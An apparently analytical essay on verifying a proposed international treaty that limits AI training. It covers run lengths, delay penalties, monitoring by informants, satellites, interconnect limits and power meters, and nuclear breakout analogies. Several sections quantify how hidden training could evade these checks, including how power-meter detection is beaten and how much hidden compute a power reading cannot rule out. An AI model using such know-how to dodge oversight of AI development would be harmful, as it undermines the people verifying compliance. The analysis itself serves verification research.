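The 4.5 months is about half of Epoch AI's 8.6 months because Rahman includes growth in spending and Epoch AI does not. Without spending growth, Rahman's other two rates give 8.5 months. Using Epoch AI's November 2026 rate for chips, 1.49-fold a year, would shorten the 4.5 months only to 4.4 (our calculations).

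Under the treaty, spending would grow by just 3% a year, so leaving that growth out raises the longest worthwhile run only from 740 days to 787. But the treaty seems to make that run 5.4 times as long when spending growth is counted, and only three times as long when it isn't (our calculations).

The longer limit weakens one of the treaty's safeguards. Scher and colleagues capped unregistered clusters at 16 H100s partly because a cluster that size would need two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations, which they considered somewhat impractical. Rahman calculates that two years is about the best length for a run once the treaty is in force.

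### What a delay costs under the treaty

We calculate that the effective compute a new project could obtain grows 3.8-fold in six months at today's rates, but only 1.28-fold at the treaty rates. A six-month delay therefore puts a developer far behind today, but only a little behind under the treaty.

The same rates convert a compute penalty into months of delay. A twofold penalty is equivalent to a delay of ln(2)/g, which is about 3 months today and 17 months under the treaty, or 6 and 18 months if spending growth doesn't count (our calculations). By slowing progress, the treaty weakens time penalties, so a delay must last three to five times as long as it would today to do as much harm as a twofold compute penalty.

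Slower progress also weakens compute penalties against a project that can keep its chips running. Suppose a six-month run needs twice the chip-months and the project can't get more chips, so it finishes six months late. By our calculations, its model would have 26% of the effective compute then available to a new project at today's rates of progress, and 78% at the treaty rates.

When progress is slower, a developer facing a severe slowdown gains less by waiting before it starts training. Without the treaty, the developer whose three-month run became ten times slower could cut the total from 30 months to about 19 by waiting. Under the treaty, its best plan is to wait five months, and it still needs more than 29 months in all (our calculation). It therefore faces nearly the whole delay, although each month sets it back less.

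These figures leave out competition, which causes most of the harm from delay in an open race. The treaty would remove lawful competitors at the frontier by banning training above the limit. A hidden project would still have to beat the models trained before the treaty, which remain in use, so a small, quick run would hardly be worth the risk. The project would have reason to hurry mainly if its government suspected another country of cheating, or if each month added to the risk of discovery.

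### How far progress would really slow

Rahman's treaty rates are informed guesses, based on correspondence with the treaty's drafters. The drafters want progress in algorithms and chips to stop, but Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic. Rahman describes the new rates as a cut of more than 75% in the pace of hardware and software progress. But in the logarithms the formula uses, the rate for algorithms falls by only 63% (our calculation). That rate makes up more than four-fifths of g under the treaty.

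Without a ban on research, limits on compute would probably not slow algorithmic progress to 50% a year. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in pre-training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each. About half could have been developed on eight H100s, or with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. If half the innovations bring half the progress, today's threefold yearly gain would fall to about 1.7-fold, or 70% a year (our calculation).

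Barnett's estimates cover only the experiments in published papers, and failed attempts or later tests at larger scale may have used much more compute. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully. The compute used to develop innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so a fixed cap would hold back more research as time passed.

Two other papers point to a much sharper slowdown. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it measures, on a log scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. If runs stopped growing and only the remaining 12% of progress continued, algorithms would improve by about 14% a year (our calculation).

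*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as the result of experiments, which need compute. In that model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Applying the same proportionality to Rahman's treaty rates for chips and spending, we calculate that algorithms would improve by about 7% a year. The paper describes its central assumption as contestable because the assumption rules out rapid progress from better software alone.

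Some estimates also suggest faster progress than Rahman assumes. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of today's algorithmic gains from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Some of the higher figures may measure something other than training efficiency. For example, *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, but this is partly due to cheaper hardware and market forces. Still, if today's rate is tenfold, Anson Ho's best guess, and the treaty cuts it by the same 63%, algorithms would improve 2.3-fold a year (our calculation).

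The research ban could also fail. Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and governments may keep inspectors out of classified programmes. Restrictions on human researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems did the research. That problem is no longer remote, given METR's finding that AI's help accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such a ban, some aimed at covert projects, but no government has tried to enforce such a ban.

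The next table shows our results for different rates of algorithmic progress. It keeps Rahman's treaty rates for chips and spending.

| Algorithms under the treaty | What would have to be true | Longest run worth doing | Progress during a six-month delay | Delay equal to a twofold compute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | Progress slows in proportion to compute | 76 months | 1.08× | 53 months |
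| 14% a year | Gains that depend on larger runs stop | 55 months | 1.12× | 38 months |
| 50% a year | Rahman's assumption | 24 months | 1.28× | 17 months |
| 1.7× a year | Compute limits halve progress and research bans add nothing | 19 months | 1.4× | 13 months |
| 2.3× a year | Today's rate is tenfold and falls by 63% | 13 months | 1.6× | 9 months |
| 3× a year | Algorithms improve as fast as Rahman assumes they do today | 10 months | 1.8× | 7 months |

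Even in the last row, a twofold compute penalty equals more than twice as many months of delay as it does today, because spending and chip performance would no longer grow quickly. Time penalties would therefore weaken even without the research ban, though the ban affects how much.

Rahman's 50% also looks too high for a treaty that achieves its purpose. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. At 50% a year, the compute needed for a given quality of model would fall 58-fold in ten years (our calculation), and the coalition would have to keep lowering its thresholds to match. A lasting treaty would need slower progress, which would make a delay even less of a penalty for the developer.

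The rates for chips and spending may not apply to a hidden project either. If the coalition tracks every new chip, the project can't get better chips by waiting or a larger cluster by spending more. Its g would then include only algorithmic progress. If that progress is 50% a year, we calculate that the longest run worth doing would be about 30 months.

### Longer exposure or greater visibility

A project that trains for two years gives inspectors, informants and spies two years to find it. Rahman expects this to push evaders towards shorter runs. But doing the same amount of computation in less time takes more chips, and therefore more money and usually more sites, all of which make a project easier to notice. Rahman concludes that some evaders, including those who train the most capable models, would accept the longer exposure and train for up to 740 days.

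Whether that is the better choice depends on how fast the risk of discovery rises with the size of the project. Suppose the monthly risk is proportional to the number of chips raised to the power a. Then

risk over the whole run = c × chips^a × months = c × chip-months × chips^(a−1)

where c reflects how good the monitoring is, and the chance of discovery is 1 − e^(−risk). For a fixed number of chip-months, only the last factor varies. If a is below 1, more chips reduce the total risk, so a short, large run is safer. If a is above 1, more chips increase it, and a long, small run is safer. If a is exactly 1, the total risk depends only on the chip-months.

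The table shows our results for a project of 120,000 chip-months. We assume that 10,000 chips carry a 3% monthly risk of discovery, an invented figure.

| a | 40,000 chips for 3 months | 10,000 chips for 12 months | 5,000 chips for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 30% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 30% | 40% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 76% | 30% | 16% |

If a compute penalty doubles the chip-months and the project runs its existing chips for twice as long, its total risk of detection doubles, whatever the value of a. If the project instead doubles its chips to finish on the original date, the risk is multiplied by 2^a. A pure delay, in which half as many chips run for twice as long, multiplies the risk by 2^(1−a). When a is 0.5, the risk rises by 41%. When a is 2, it falls by half, so a rule that forces the project onto fewer chips makes it harder to find.

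Monitoring can also restore some of the time pressure that the treaty removes. Suppose a project faces a yearly risk h of being discovered, regardless of its size, and loses everything if that happens. Its expected result is then proportional to L × e^(−(g+h)L), where L is the length of the run in years, so the longest run worth doing falls from 1/g to 1/(g + h). A discovery risk of 3% a month would reduce Rahman's 740 days to about 14 months. Bringing the limit back to today's 4.5 months would require a risk of about 18% a month, enough to expose 89% of projects within a year (our calculations).

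### Which monitoring favours which kind of run

Monitoring that relies on people tends to have a low a. A project needs roughly the same experts whether it uses 10,000 chips or 40,000, and there are few such experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. Under their draft, officials would interview these people and track where they work. The chance that someone talks, or that others notice an expert's absence, grows with every month but depends little on the number of chips, so an evader facing such monitoring is better off with a short, large run.

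The value of a rises towards 1 if the project is spread over many sites, because each site needs technicians who could report the project. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes to count a cluster's memory as well as its speed when deciding whether the owner must register it. MIRI estimates that a project using unregistered clusters would then need five times as many sites. The draft treaty also promises asylum to whistleblowers, and Rahman suggests paying them, as the US securities regulator does when it gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty.

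Checks of chip records also have an *a* of about 1, since each missing chip gives an auditor another discrepancy to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for, which roughly limits the size of any hidden cluster.

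Random inspections add little to the chance of finding a hidden project, whatever its size. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country per year, each at 24 hours' notice. If 500 buildings in a country could plausibly house the project, inspecting 20 at random would give a 4% chance of finding it in a year (our calculation). Inspectors therefore need a tip or other intelligence to direct them.

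Data centres start to stand out in satellite images and electricity records at a certain size, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. In one test they cite, software that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. They caution that their figure rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They add that nobody could fully rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

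Far above that size, discovery is already likely and more chips add little to the risk, so a falls again. The formula also treats each month as a fresh chance of discovery, but a facility that looks ordinary in one satellite image will probably look ordinary in the next. Similarly, most of the risk from a large chip purchase comes at the time of purchase. Risks that arise once and grow with size favour long, small runs even more strongly than the formula suggests.

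By slowing chip design, the treaty keeps large projects visible to satellites for longer. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and chip performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for five years, the same computing power would need only about 12 megawatts (our calculation), close to the size at which satellites begin to miss data centres. A ban on designing more efficient chips would slow this fall in power use, but it would also make delay a weaker penalty for large projects.

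A real project faces several kinds of monitoring at once. Suppose one has an a of 0, like the risk from people, and another has an a of 2, like the risk from satellites near their limit. The safest project size is then intermediate, where the two contribute equally to the risk. Doubling the strength of either raises the project's minimum risk by 41%. But stronger monitoring of people makes the safest run 29% shorter, while stronger satellite monitoring makes it 41% longer (our calculations). Satellites can therefore delay the finished model even if they don't find the project.

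A company's larger risk is probably that someone will report the project. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against evaders that aren't states, which makes a long run dangerous for them, but as weak against states. Challenge inspections also require consensus on the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the US and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The two countries would have to rely more on their own intelligence about each other, including satellite images. Rahman's prediction of runs of up to two years therefore fits a state better than a company.

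MIRI thinks a hidden project is very unlikely to stay secret under all these measures combined. But its argument is about projects with tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. A state that put its chips in one guarded facility would need far fewer people, and Rahman concedes that no single measure defeats a determined state.

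## Monitored data centres: a hundredfold slowdown and a doubled compute bill

A developer that can't keep a data centre secret may train in one that inspectors already know about, while declaring that its chips only serve users. Two proposed checks would make this harder without giving inspectors access to the developer's code or models. One limits traffic between groups of chips, which makes a forbidden run take far longer. The other meters the power supply, and hiding a run from the meter increases the compute it needs.

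### Why training needs more traffic than serving users

A group of chips that serves users receives and returns text, and doesn't need to exchange data with other groups. Groups that train one model together must combine their gradients after every step, and a gradient contains one number for every parameter of the model.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart compare how much traffic training and serving users require between groups of chips. Their example is the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained in groups of 128 H100s. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its gradient is about 810 gigabytes. A training step takes 6.2 seconds, so each group has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. The same group serving users would need about 85 kilobytes a second, even at a generous estimate. Training therefore needs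 about 1.5 million times as much traffic between groups.

A limit set between those two figures severely restricts training but barely affects serving users. The chips within a group keep their fast links, because a large model needs several chips working closely together even to answer one question.

### From RAND's "fixed set" to a four-chip prototype

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research institute, first proposed the "fixed set" in 2024, a small group of chips that have fast links to each other but are hard to connect to any others. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a looser version, with an adjustable cap on how many chips may connect or on the total bandwidth between them.

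Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chips to the network equipment so that it could apply to chips already in use. Inspectors and cameras could confirm that the equipment stayed in place, but a government leaving the treaty could remove it quickly. They suggested a limit of 125 kilobytes a second for each group of 128 chips. Loading the Llama model at that speed would take 75 days, so they would allow full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

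Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a small prototype with four A100 chips in two servers. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while answering text requests sent about 10 kilobytes. Image generation was the most demanding service, peaking at about 700 kilobytes a second. Based on these results, they proposed a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second.

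They also tried low-communication training, in which each server trains alone for hundreds of steps before the servers exchange results. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to roughly 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still reached 150 to 200 megabytes a second, and the monitor detected them.

The prototype confirms that the gap in traffic exists on real hardware, but it is weak evidence about security. The monitor ran as software on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially easy to deceive. They also estimate that a modern group of 72 chips serving DeepSeek's R1 model needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, so the limit may be too tight for larger machines. Verifiers would have to raise it for those machines, and a higher limit slows training less.

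### Three months becomes 25 years

An operator could accept the slow network and train for longer. Sarbakysh and Moskvin reply that a reasonable limit would slow training prohibitively, for example by a factor of 100. A three-month run would then take 300 months, or 25 years. We calculate that this is 35 times as long as the longest run worth doing at Epoch AI's 2025 rates of progress, and about 12 times as long as the longest worth doing at Rahman's treaty rates.

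The hundredfold figure is a design target that nobody has measured. Scher and Thiergart chose it first and then looked for a limit that would produce it. They assumed that an evader could cut its traffic 10,000-fold by exchanging gradients a hundred times less often and compressing each exchange a hundredfold. The group would then need 13.1 megabytes a second, 105 times their limit of 125 kilobytes. The limit in the 2026 prototype is eight times looser, so on the same assumptions it slows training only thirteenfold, and the three-month run takes 39 months.

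The table shows how long the run would take for other cuts in traffic (our calculations).

| Cut in traffic | Limit of 125 kilobytes a second | Limit of 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 262 years | 33 years |
| 10,000-fold | 26 years | 39 months |
| 100,000-fold | 31 months | 4 months |

The 10,000-fold cut is an extrapolation. Scher and Thiergart multiplied savings from separate experiments, most of them on models of about a billion parameters or fewer, and the compression result came from fine-tuning. The prototype achieved a hundredfold cut, and the developers of INTELLECT-1, a public model with about 10 billion parameters, reported a cut of roughly 400-fold. With a 400-fold cut, even the looser limit would slow training by a factor of more than 300 (our calculation). The estimate of a hundredfold slowdown is therefore cautious given what developers have achieved in practice,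 but a single large improvement in low-communication training could make it too high.

Extra chips do little to shorten such a run. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each exchange moves about 8 gigabytes. At 125 kilobytes a second, that takes 18 hours (our calculation), regardless of the number of groups or the speed of their chips. Adding groups would help mainly by enlarging the batch, and larger batches soon stop reducing the number of training steps needed. The network limit is therefore almost purely a time penalty for a developer that could otherwise avoid a delay by buying more chips.

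The slowdown is also expensive if the chips stand idle during the waits. Keeping 10,000 chips on one run for 25 years uses 3 million chip-months, which would cost about $6 billion at October 2026 rents, compared with $60 million for the original run (our calculations). The waits last for hours, so the operator could recover part of that by serving paying users in the meantime.

An operator facing a 25-year run would do better to wait for improved algorithms and train later. Faster chips would not help, because the network limits the speed of training. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the best plan is to wait about three years and then train for 11 months, which takes 47 months in all. If they improve by 50% a year, as Rahman assumes under a treaty, the total is a little over eight years (our calculations). With a hundredfold slowdown, four to eight years is therefore a more realistic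 estimate of the time to a finished model than 25, and it is still far longer than the lead any laboratory hopes to gain.

### Lucid Computing's estimate of 350 times

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* puts the penalty at 350 times or more. The company sells verification technology, so it has an interest in a high number, and it acknowledges that an AI model, Claude, produced the analysis behind the estimate. Nobody has yet built the design or tried to defeat it.

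In this design a group is one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, enough to serve a model with 6 trillion parameters. The rack may send and receive 125 megabytes a second, a thousand times what Scher and Thiergart would allow a group. Most of the penalty comes from the size of the forbidden model, which has 60 trillion parameters. Training it takes the memory of 36 to 71 racks, so the parts of a single copy have to communicate constantly over the slow links between racks. A router also sends each incoming request to a random rack, which makes it hard for particular racks to work together.

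Lucid Computing states the penalty as a multiple of chip-hours, so the operator can use more chips or take longer. Without restrictions, a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months. If it needed 350 times as many chip-hours, it would take more than 87 years on the same chips. Finishing in three months would take about 11 million chips (our calculations), more than half of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Lucid Computing also estimates an intermediate case, with a multiple of about 370, in which the run would occupy 720,000 chips for four years and use chip time worth $50 billion to $100 billion.

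Most of the assumptions behind the floor favour the operator, and the central estimates run from 1,000 to 10,000 times. But the floor is uncertain, and the summary of the analysis gives only a penalty of at least 100 times. Two unproven techniques together would reduce the floor to about 140. If the operator defeated one particular safeguard, the floor could drop to about 25. By our calculations, a penalty of 25 times would turn three months into just over six years on the same chips, or raise the number of chips needed to finish on time from 32,000 to 800,000. All these penalties also fall in proportion if the verifier allows more traffic.

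The estimate does not cover models that fit inside one rack. Lucid Computing leaves those to a later, more intrusive check, in which a verifier repeats part of the work and compares the results. This is a large omission, because at the speed the analysis assumes, one rack could perform 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 40 days. The three-month run on 10,000 H100s would take one rack a little over three years (our calculations). A network limit on racks of this size would hold back models larger than today's, but it would not enforce the draft treaty.

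### Training that needs less traffic

All these slowdowns apply to pre-training, in which the groups update every parameter together. Later stages of training can need much less traffic.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training then makes the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is the same kind of work as serving users, so a network limit barely affects it. If a share s of the original running time needs traffic between groups, and the limit slows that share a hundredfold, then

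slowdown = 1 + 99 × s

The table applies the formula to a three-month run (our calculations).

| Share of the run that needs heavy traffic | Slowdown | Length of a three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100× | 25 years |
| 10% | 11× | 33 months |
| 1% | 2× | 6 months |

Scher and Thiergart foresaw a related problem with synthetic data. If a developer spends most of its compute using one model to generate training text for another, only the training needs the network. The total compute stays the same, but the limit slows only a small part of it.

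The training runs in the four-chip prototype were fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, and they still sent gigabytes a second between the servers. But a form of fine-tuning called LoRA trains only a small fraction of the parameters, so the groups exchange correspondingly less data. A hundredfold cut in traffic cancels a hundredfold slowdown. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list reinforcement learning and LoRA as open weaknesses and have not tested either.

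Neither method produces a new base model, so the limit still protects against a developer without one. It protects much less against a developer that already has a strong base model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's. A treaty that let existing models stay in use would leave many such base models available.

Low-communication training also keeps improving. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites work at Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold, and concludes that fixed sets may offer modest benefits now but could lose them rapidly. Scher and Thiergart had already allowed for even larger savings. They expect the gap in bandwidth between gradients and text to narrow without closing, so verifiers would have to keep lowering the limit. But verifiers couldn't lower it much, because the proposed limit of 125 kilobytes a second is only about one and a half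 times what Scher and Thiergart estimate a busy group needs to serve text.

### A power meter outside the operator's control

During each training step, chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange gradients. In a large run, this cycle repeats about once a second. Serving users produces no such steady cycle, because requests arrive at irregular times and vary in length.

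Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could detect the beat. They tracked changes in its speed with a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. The verifier would own the meter, so the check would not depend on the operator's hardware or staff. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

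The study simulated a data centre's power use because it had no measurements from a real one. It used a published model of training loads and its own model of the load from serving users. In each simulation, one large job took up 90% of the computing load and several small training jobs shared the rest. The detector used five minutes of power readings to classify the large job as training or not. With false alarms in 1% of these five-minute windows, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs.

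The team then tried eight ways of hiding training, at 46 settings in all. At 43 settings, the detector still caught at least 95% of windows. The most successful setting hid 55% of them, and a variant hid 73%. Both kept the chips running at full speed, but the model needed more training to reach the same quality.

The verifier sees 288 windows over a day and can combine the evidence from them. The next table gives the results for 200 simulated runs of each kind, at a target of one false alarm in a thousand runs. The last two columns are our conversions for a three-month run.

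| Five-minute windows hidden | Runs caught in six hours | Runs caught in a day | Extra compute | Length on the same chips | Chips needed to keep the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100% | 100% | 267% | 11 months | 3.7 times as many |
| 73% | 75% | 87% | 93% | 5.8 months | 1.9 times as many |

The strategy that needed 267% extra compute hid training less well than the one that needed 93%, and the meter detected every run that used it. The relevant figure is therefore 93%, or 81% after the team tuned the training settings for both the honest and the hidden run. At 81%, the three-month run takes 5.4 months.

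### Whether the 13% escape rate falls over time

After a day, 13% of the runs with the stronger strategy had escaped detection. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up on average, and Kimpson and colleagues conclude that their test would not catch these however long it ran. If each day were an independent chance of detection, fewer than one run in a million would escape for a week (our calculation), but the study doesn't support that assumption because a run changes little from one day to the next.

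On this evidence, about one such run in eight would also escape for three months. This estimate comes from only 200 simulated runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 18% (our calculation). It is also an average, so an operator who knew in advance which runs escape would have better odds, and the team assumes that the operator knows exactly how the detector works.

The test caught 44% of the runs within an hour and 75% within six. A run that gets through its first day has already faced nearly all the risk of being found by this meter. Running for longer therefore adds little to that risk, but each month adds to the risk from whistleblowers.

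### What the extra compute costs

In the example with 10,000 chips, 93% more compute means 27,900 additional chip-months, which would cost about $56 million at October 2026 rents (our calculation). That is much less than a leading laboratory would lose by finishing 2.8 months late. A laboratory with spare chips would use 19,300 chips instead of 10,000 and finish on time, provided the extra chips still shorten the run.

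The extra operations also count towards any threshold set in FLOP, whereas time lost on a slow network does not. The example run grows from 3 × 10²⁵ to 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations (our calculation).

The size of this penalty at the frontier is uncertain. Kimpson and colleagues measured it on a model with 30 million parameters, trained on 400 million tokens with one A100. For the strategy with the larger penalty, they also predicted the penalty from the 2018 theory of noisy gradients. The prediction was 163% at the noise level they measured, well below the 267% they observed, and ranged from 53% to 184% at other noise levels. A frontier run would probably have a different noise level, so its penalty could also differ.

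Some other ways of hiding training slow it less. In tests on a single H200 chip, which Kimpson and colleagues cite, four strategies reduced throughput by 28% to 69%. Losses of that size would lengthen a three-month run to between a little over four months and almost ten (our calculations). The tests used a sensor beside the chip, which records far more detail than a meter on the building's supply, so the results don't show whether the same strategies would work against the building's meter.

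Inspectors would have to treat an alarm as a reason to look further, not as proof that anyone had trained a model. The team simulated five kinds of non-training work with a similar rhythm, and several versions of the detector flagged each kind at least 97% of the time. Permitted fine-tuning would also set off the meter. A data centre with many regular jobs could produce so many alarms that a real violation attracted little notice.

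### How much hidden work a power reading can't rule out

A verifier may also want to know how much computing took place, whatever its purpose. Every operation uses energy, so the metered energy use should put an upper bound on the amount of computing done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how tight that bound is in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

Their bound is the largest amount of undeclared work consistent with the meter reading, as a share of what the machine could do at its peak speed. It assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work took place. The bound is loose because some operations use far more energy than others, up to 25 times as much among those they measured on an A100. The verifier therefore can't tell whether a reading reflects a few operations that use a lot of energy or many that use little. The bound also accounts for the machine's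 capacity, since hidden work has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free.

With only the meter and a check on the number format of the declared work, the bound on hidden work is 116%. It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. The bound is a theoretical worst case, but in an experiment the team hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while keeping total energy use within the range possible for honest work.

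These shares refer to peak speed, of which an open run typically achieves about 40%, so

length of hidden run = length of open run × 40% ÷ hidden share

The table applies this to the three-month run on 10,000 chips (our calculations). Each row adds a condition to the ones above it. The lengths shown are minimums because the bound is an upper limit on hidden work.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden share of peak | Shortest hidden run | Chips needed for three months |
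|---|---|---|---|
| The power reading and the declared number format | 116% | 3 months | 10,000 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it | 34% | 3.5 months | 12,000 |
| Hidden work costs as much energy as a real language model's | 7.1% | 17 months | 56,000 |
| The chips are active the whole time | 5.9% | 20 months | 68,000 |

A meter alone imposes no delay, because the 41% in the experiment is about as much as an open run achieves. The long delays depend on conditions that verifiers can't yet meet. Repeating the declared work helps only if the verifier knows how fast the operator's chips were running, and there is no usable way to check that. Without that knowledge, the bound stays near 100%. The estimate of how much compute realistic hidden work needs comes from two test cases built from one layer of one language model, so other useful work may need less. The measurements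 also come from a single type of chip.

If verifiers could reach 5.9%, the penalty would be mostly delay, as with a slow network. The chips would still earn money from declared work while the hidden run used a small part of their capacity. Twenty months is more than twice the longest run worth doing at today's rates, but less than Rahman's 740 days.

A larger data centre shortens that delay. The largest known one has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If the bound held for a whole building, which Kimpson and colleagues do not claim, 5.9% of this one's peak would equal the normal training output of about 220,000 chips. That is enough for a run of 10²⁷ operations, by an estimate reported in Transformer. The example run would take about four days. Stretching it to 8.6 months there would require a bound below 0.1%, more than sixty times tighter than the best so far (our calculations).

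## A secret advance during a pause: time to detect and time to respond

When evading the limits slows training, other countries gain time to detect the evasion and respond. If it stretches a three-month run to twelve months, they have nine more months before the model is ready. If evasion instead requires more compute and the evader adds enough chips, the run still takes three months and other countries gain no time, though the larger operation may be easier to detect. The response window is the time between detecting a breach and the breach becoming decisive.

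### Deadlines for nuclear inspectors

Nuclear inspectors have worked with such deadlines for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and it expects the risk of early detection to deter them. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes the agency's formal objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material." A significant quantity is roughly what a country needs for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Detection is timely if it comes before the country could turn the material into a weapon.

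The deadline therefore depends on the material. The agency estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb, cautiously assuming that the country has already built and tested everything else. The table shows these estimates beside the detection goals that Cochran lists.

| Material | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
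| The same materials in chemical compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran finds the one-month goal puzzling, because a country that starts with metal could finish the parts weeks before the deadline. Even if inspectors found the diversion within days, it would be too late for diplomacy, because the agency's staff would still have to report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council. Faster inspection can't solve this problem when the breach takes only a week or two, so the remaining option is to make the breach take longer.

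### Breakout time in the 2015 Iran agreement

The negotiators of the 2015 agreement between Iran, the United States and other powers aimed for a breakout time of at least a year. Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb if it stopped holding back. It doesn't include the time needed to build the bomb, as the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* points out.

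According to the White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, Iran's breakout time before the agreement was two to three months. Iran then had nearly 20,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agreement cut them to 6,104 of the oldest type and reduced the uranium stockpile by 98%, which raised breakout time to 12 months or more. If breakout time is inversely proportional to the number of centrifuges, the cut in centrifuges alone would have raised it to 6.5 to 10 months (our calculation). A cap on an AI developer's chips similarly lengthens a training run.

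The agreement also provided for close monitoring and allowed the UN, the US and the EU to restore sanctions quickly if Iran cheated. But the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that, as the limits expired from year 13, breakout time would fall from a year to about ten weeks, even if Iran kept every promise. The United States left the agreement in 2018, according to an encyclopedia article on doc.surf, and by December 2020 breakout time was already back to three or four months, according to the Arms Control Association (2021).

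### A pause while compute keeps growing

The warning time in an AI agreement could shrink even if none of its limits expire. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop improving their most capable AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. One country is six months behind the other. Both keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months.

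If the follower secretly breaks the pause, it advances in two ways. It does its own research, which speeds up as its compute grows, and it absorbs knowledge that the leader already has, which Gan calls diffusion. In simplified form,

follower's monthly progress = own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap

Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but it fades as the gap closes, so the follower has to make most of the final progress on its own. The follower therefore needs 12 months, not six, to reach the level where the leader stopped.

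A follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more compute to close the same gap, so it catches up in less time. Gan treats the leader's position as lost once the follower catches up, and measures the response window from the day the breach begins. Monitoring has to produce a finding within that window.

| Month of the pause when the follower starts | Months it needs to catch up | Monthly rate of discovery needed to deter it |
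|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 3.2% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 3.7% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 4.4% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 5.4% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 6.7% |

The last column comes from a game in which each outcome has a value for each country. Keeping the pause is worth 2.5, an open race 1.0, and a breach that the other side doesn't answer 3.2 to the country that commits it. If the other side discovers the breach in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets only the 1.0 of an open race. Cheating doesn't pay if

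chance of discovery × 1.0 + chance of escape × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This holds when the chance of discovery within the window is at least 32%. That requires a discovery rate of 3.2% a month over a 12-month window, or 6.7% a month over 5.74 months.

Better monitoring also costs more. In the example, each percentage point added to the monthly chance of discovery costs each country 0.27. The pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay for more than about 5.6% a month. At that rate, the total chance of discovery reaches the 32% needed to deter cheating only if the response window is at least 6.89 months long. This minimum is the critical response window. The follower's catch-up time falls to this length in month 18.9. Until then cooperation is supportable, meaning that both countries can still gain from the pause after paying for enough monitoring to deter cheating. After that,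 they could still deter a breach, but the monitoring would cost more than they gain from the pause.

### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
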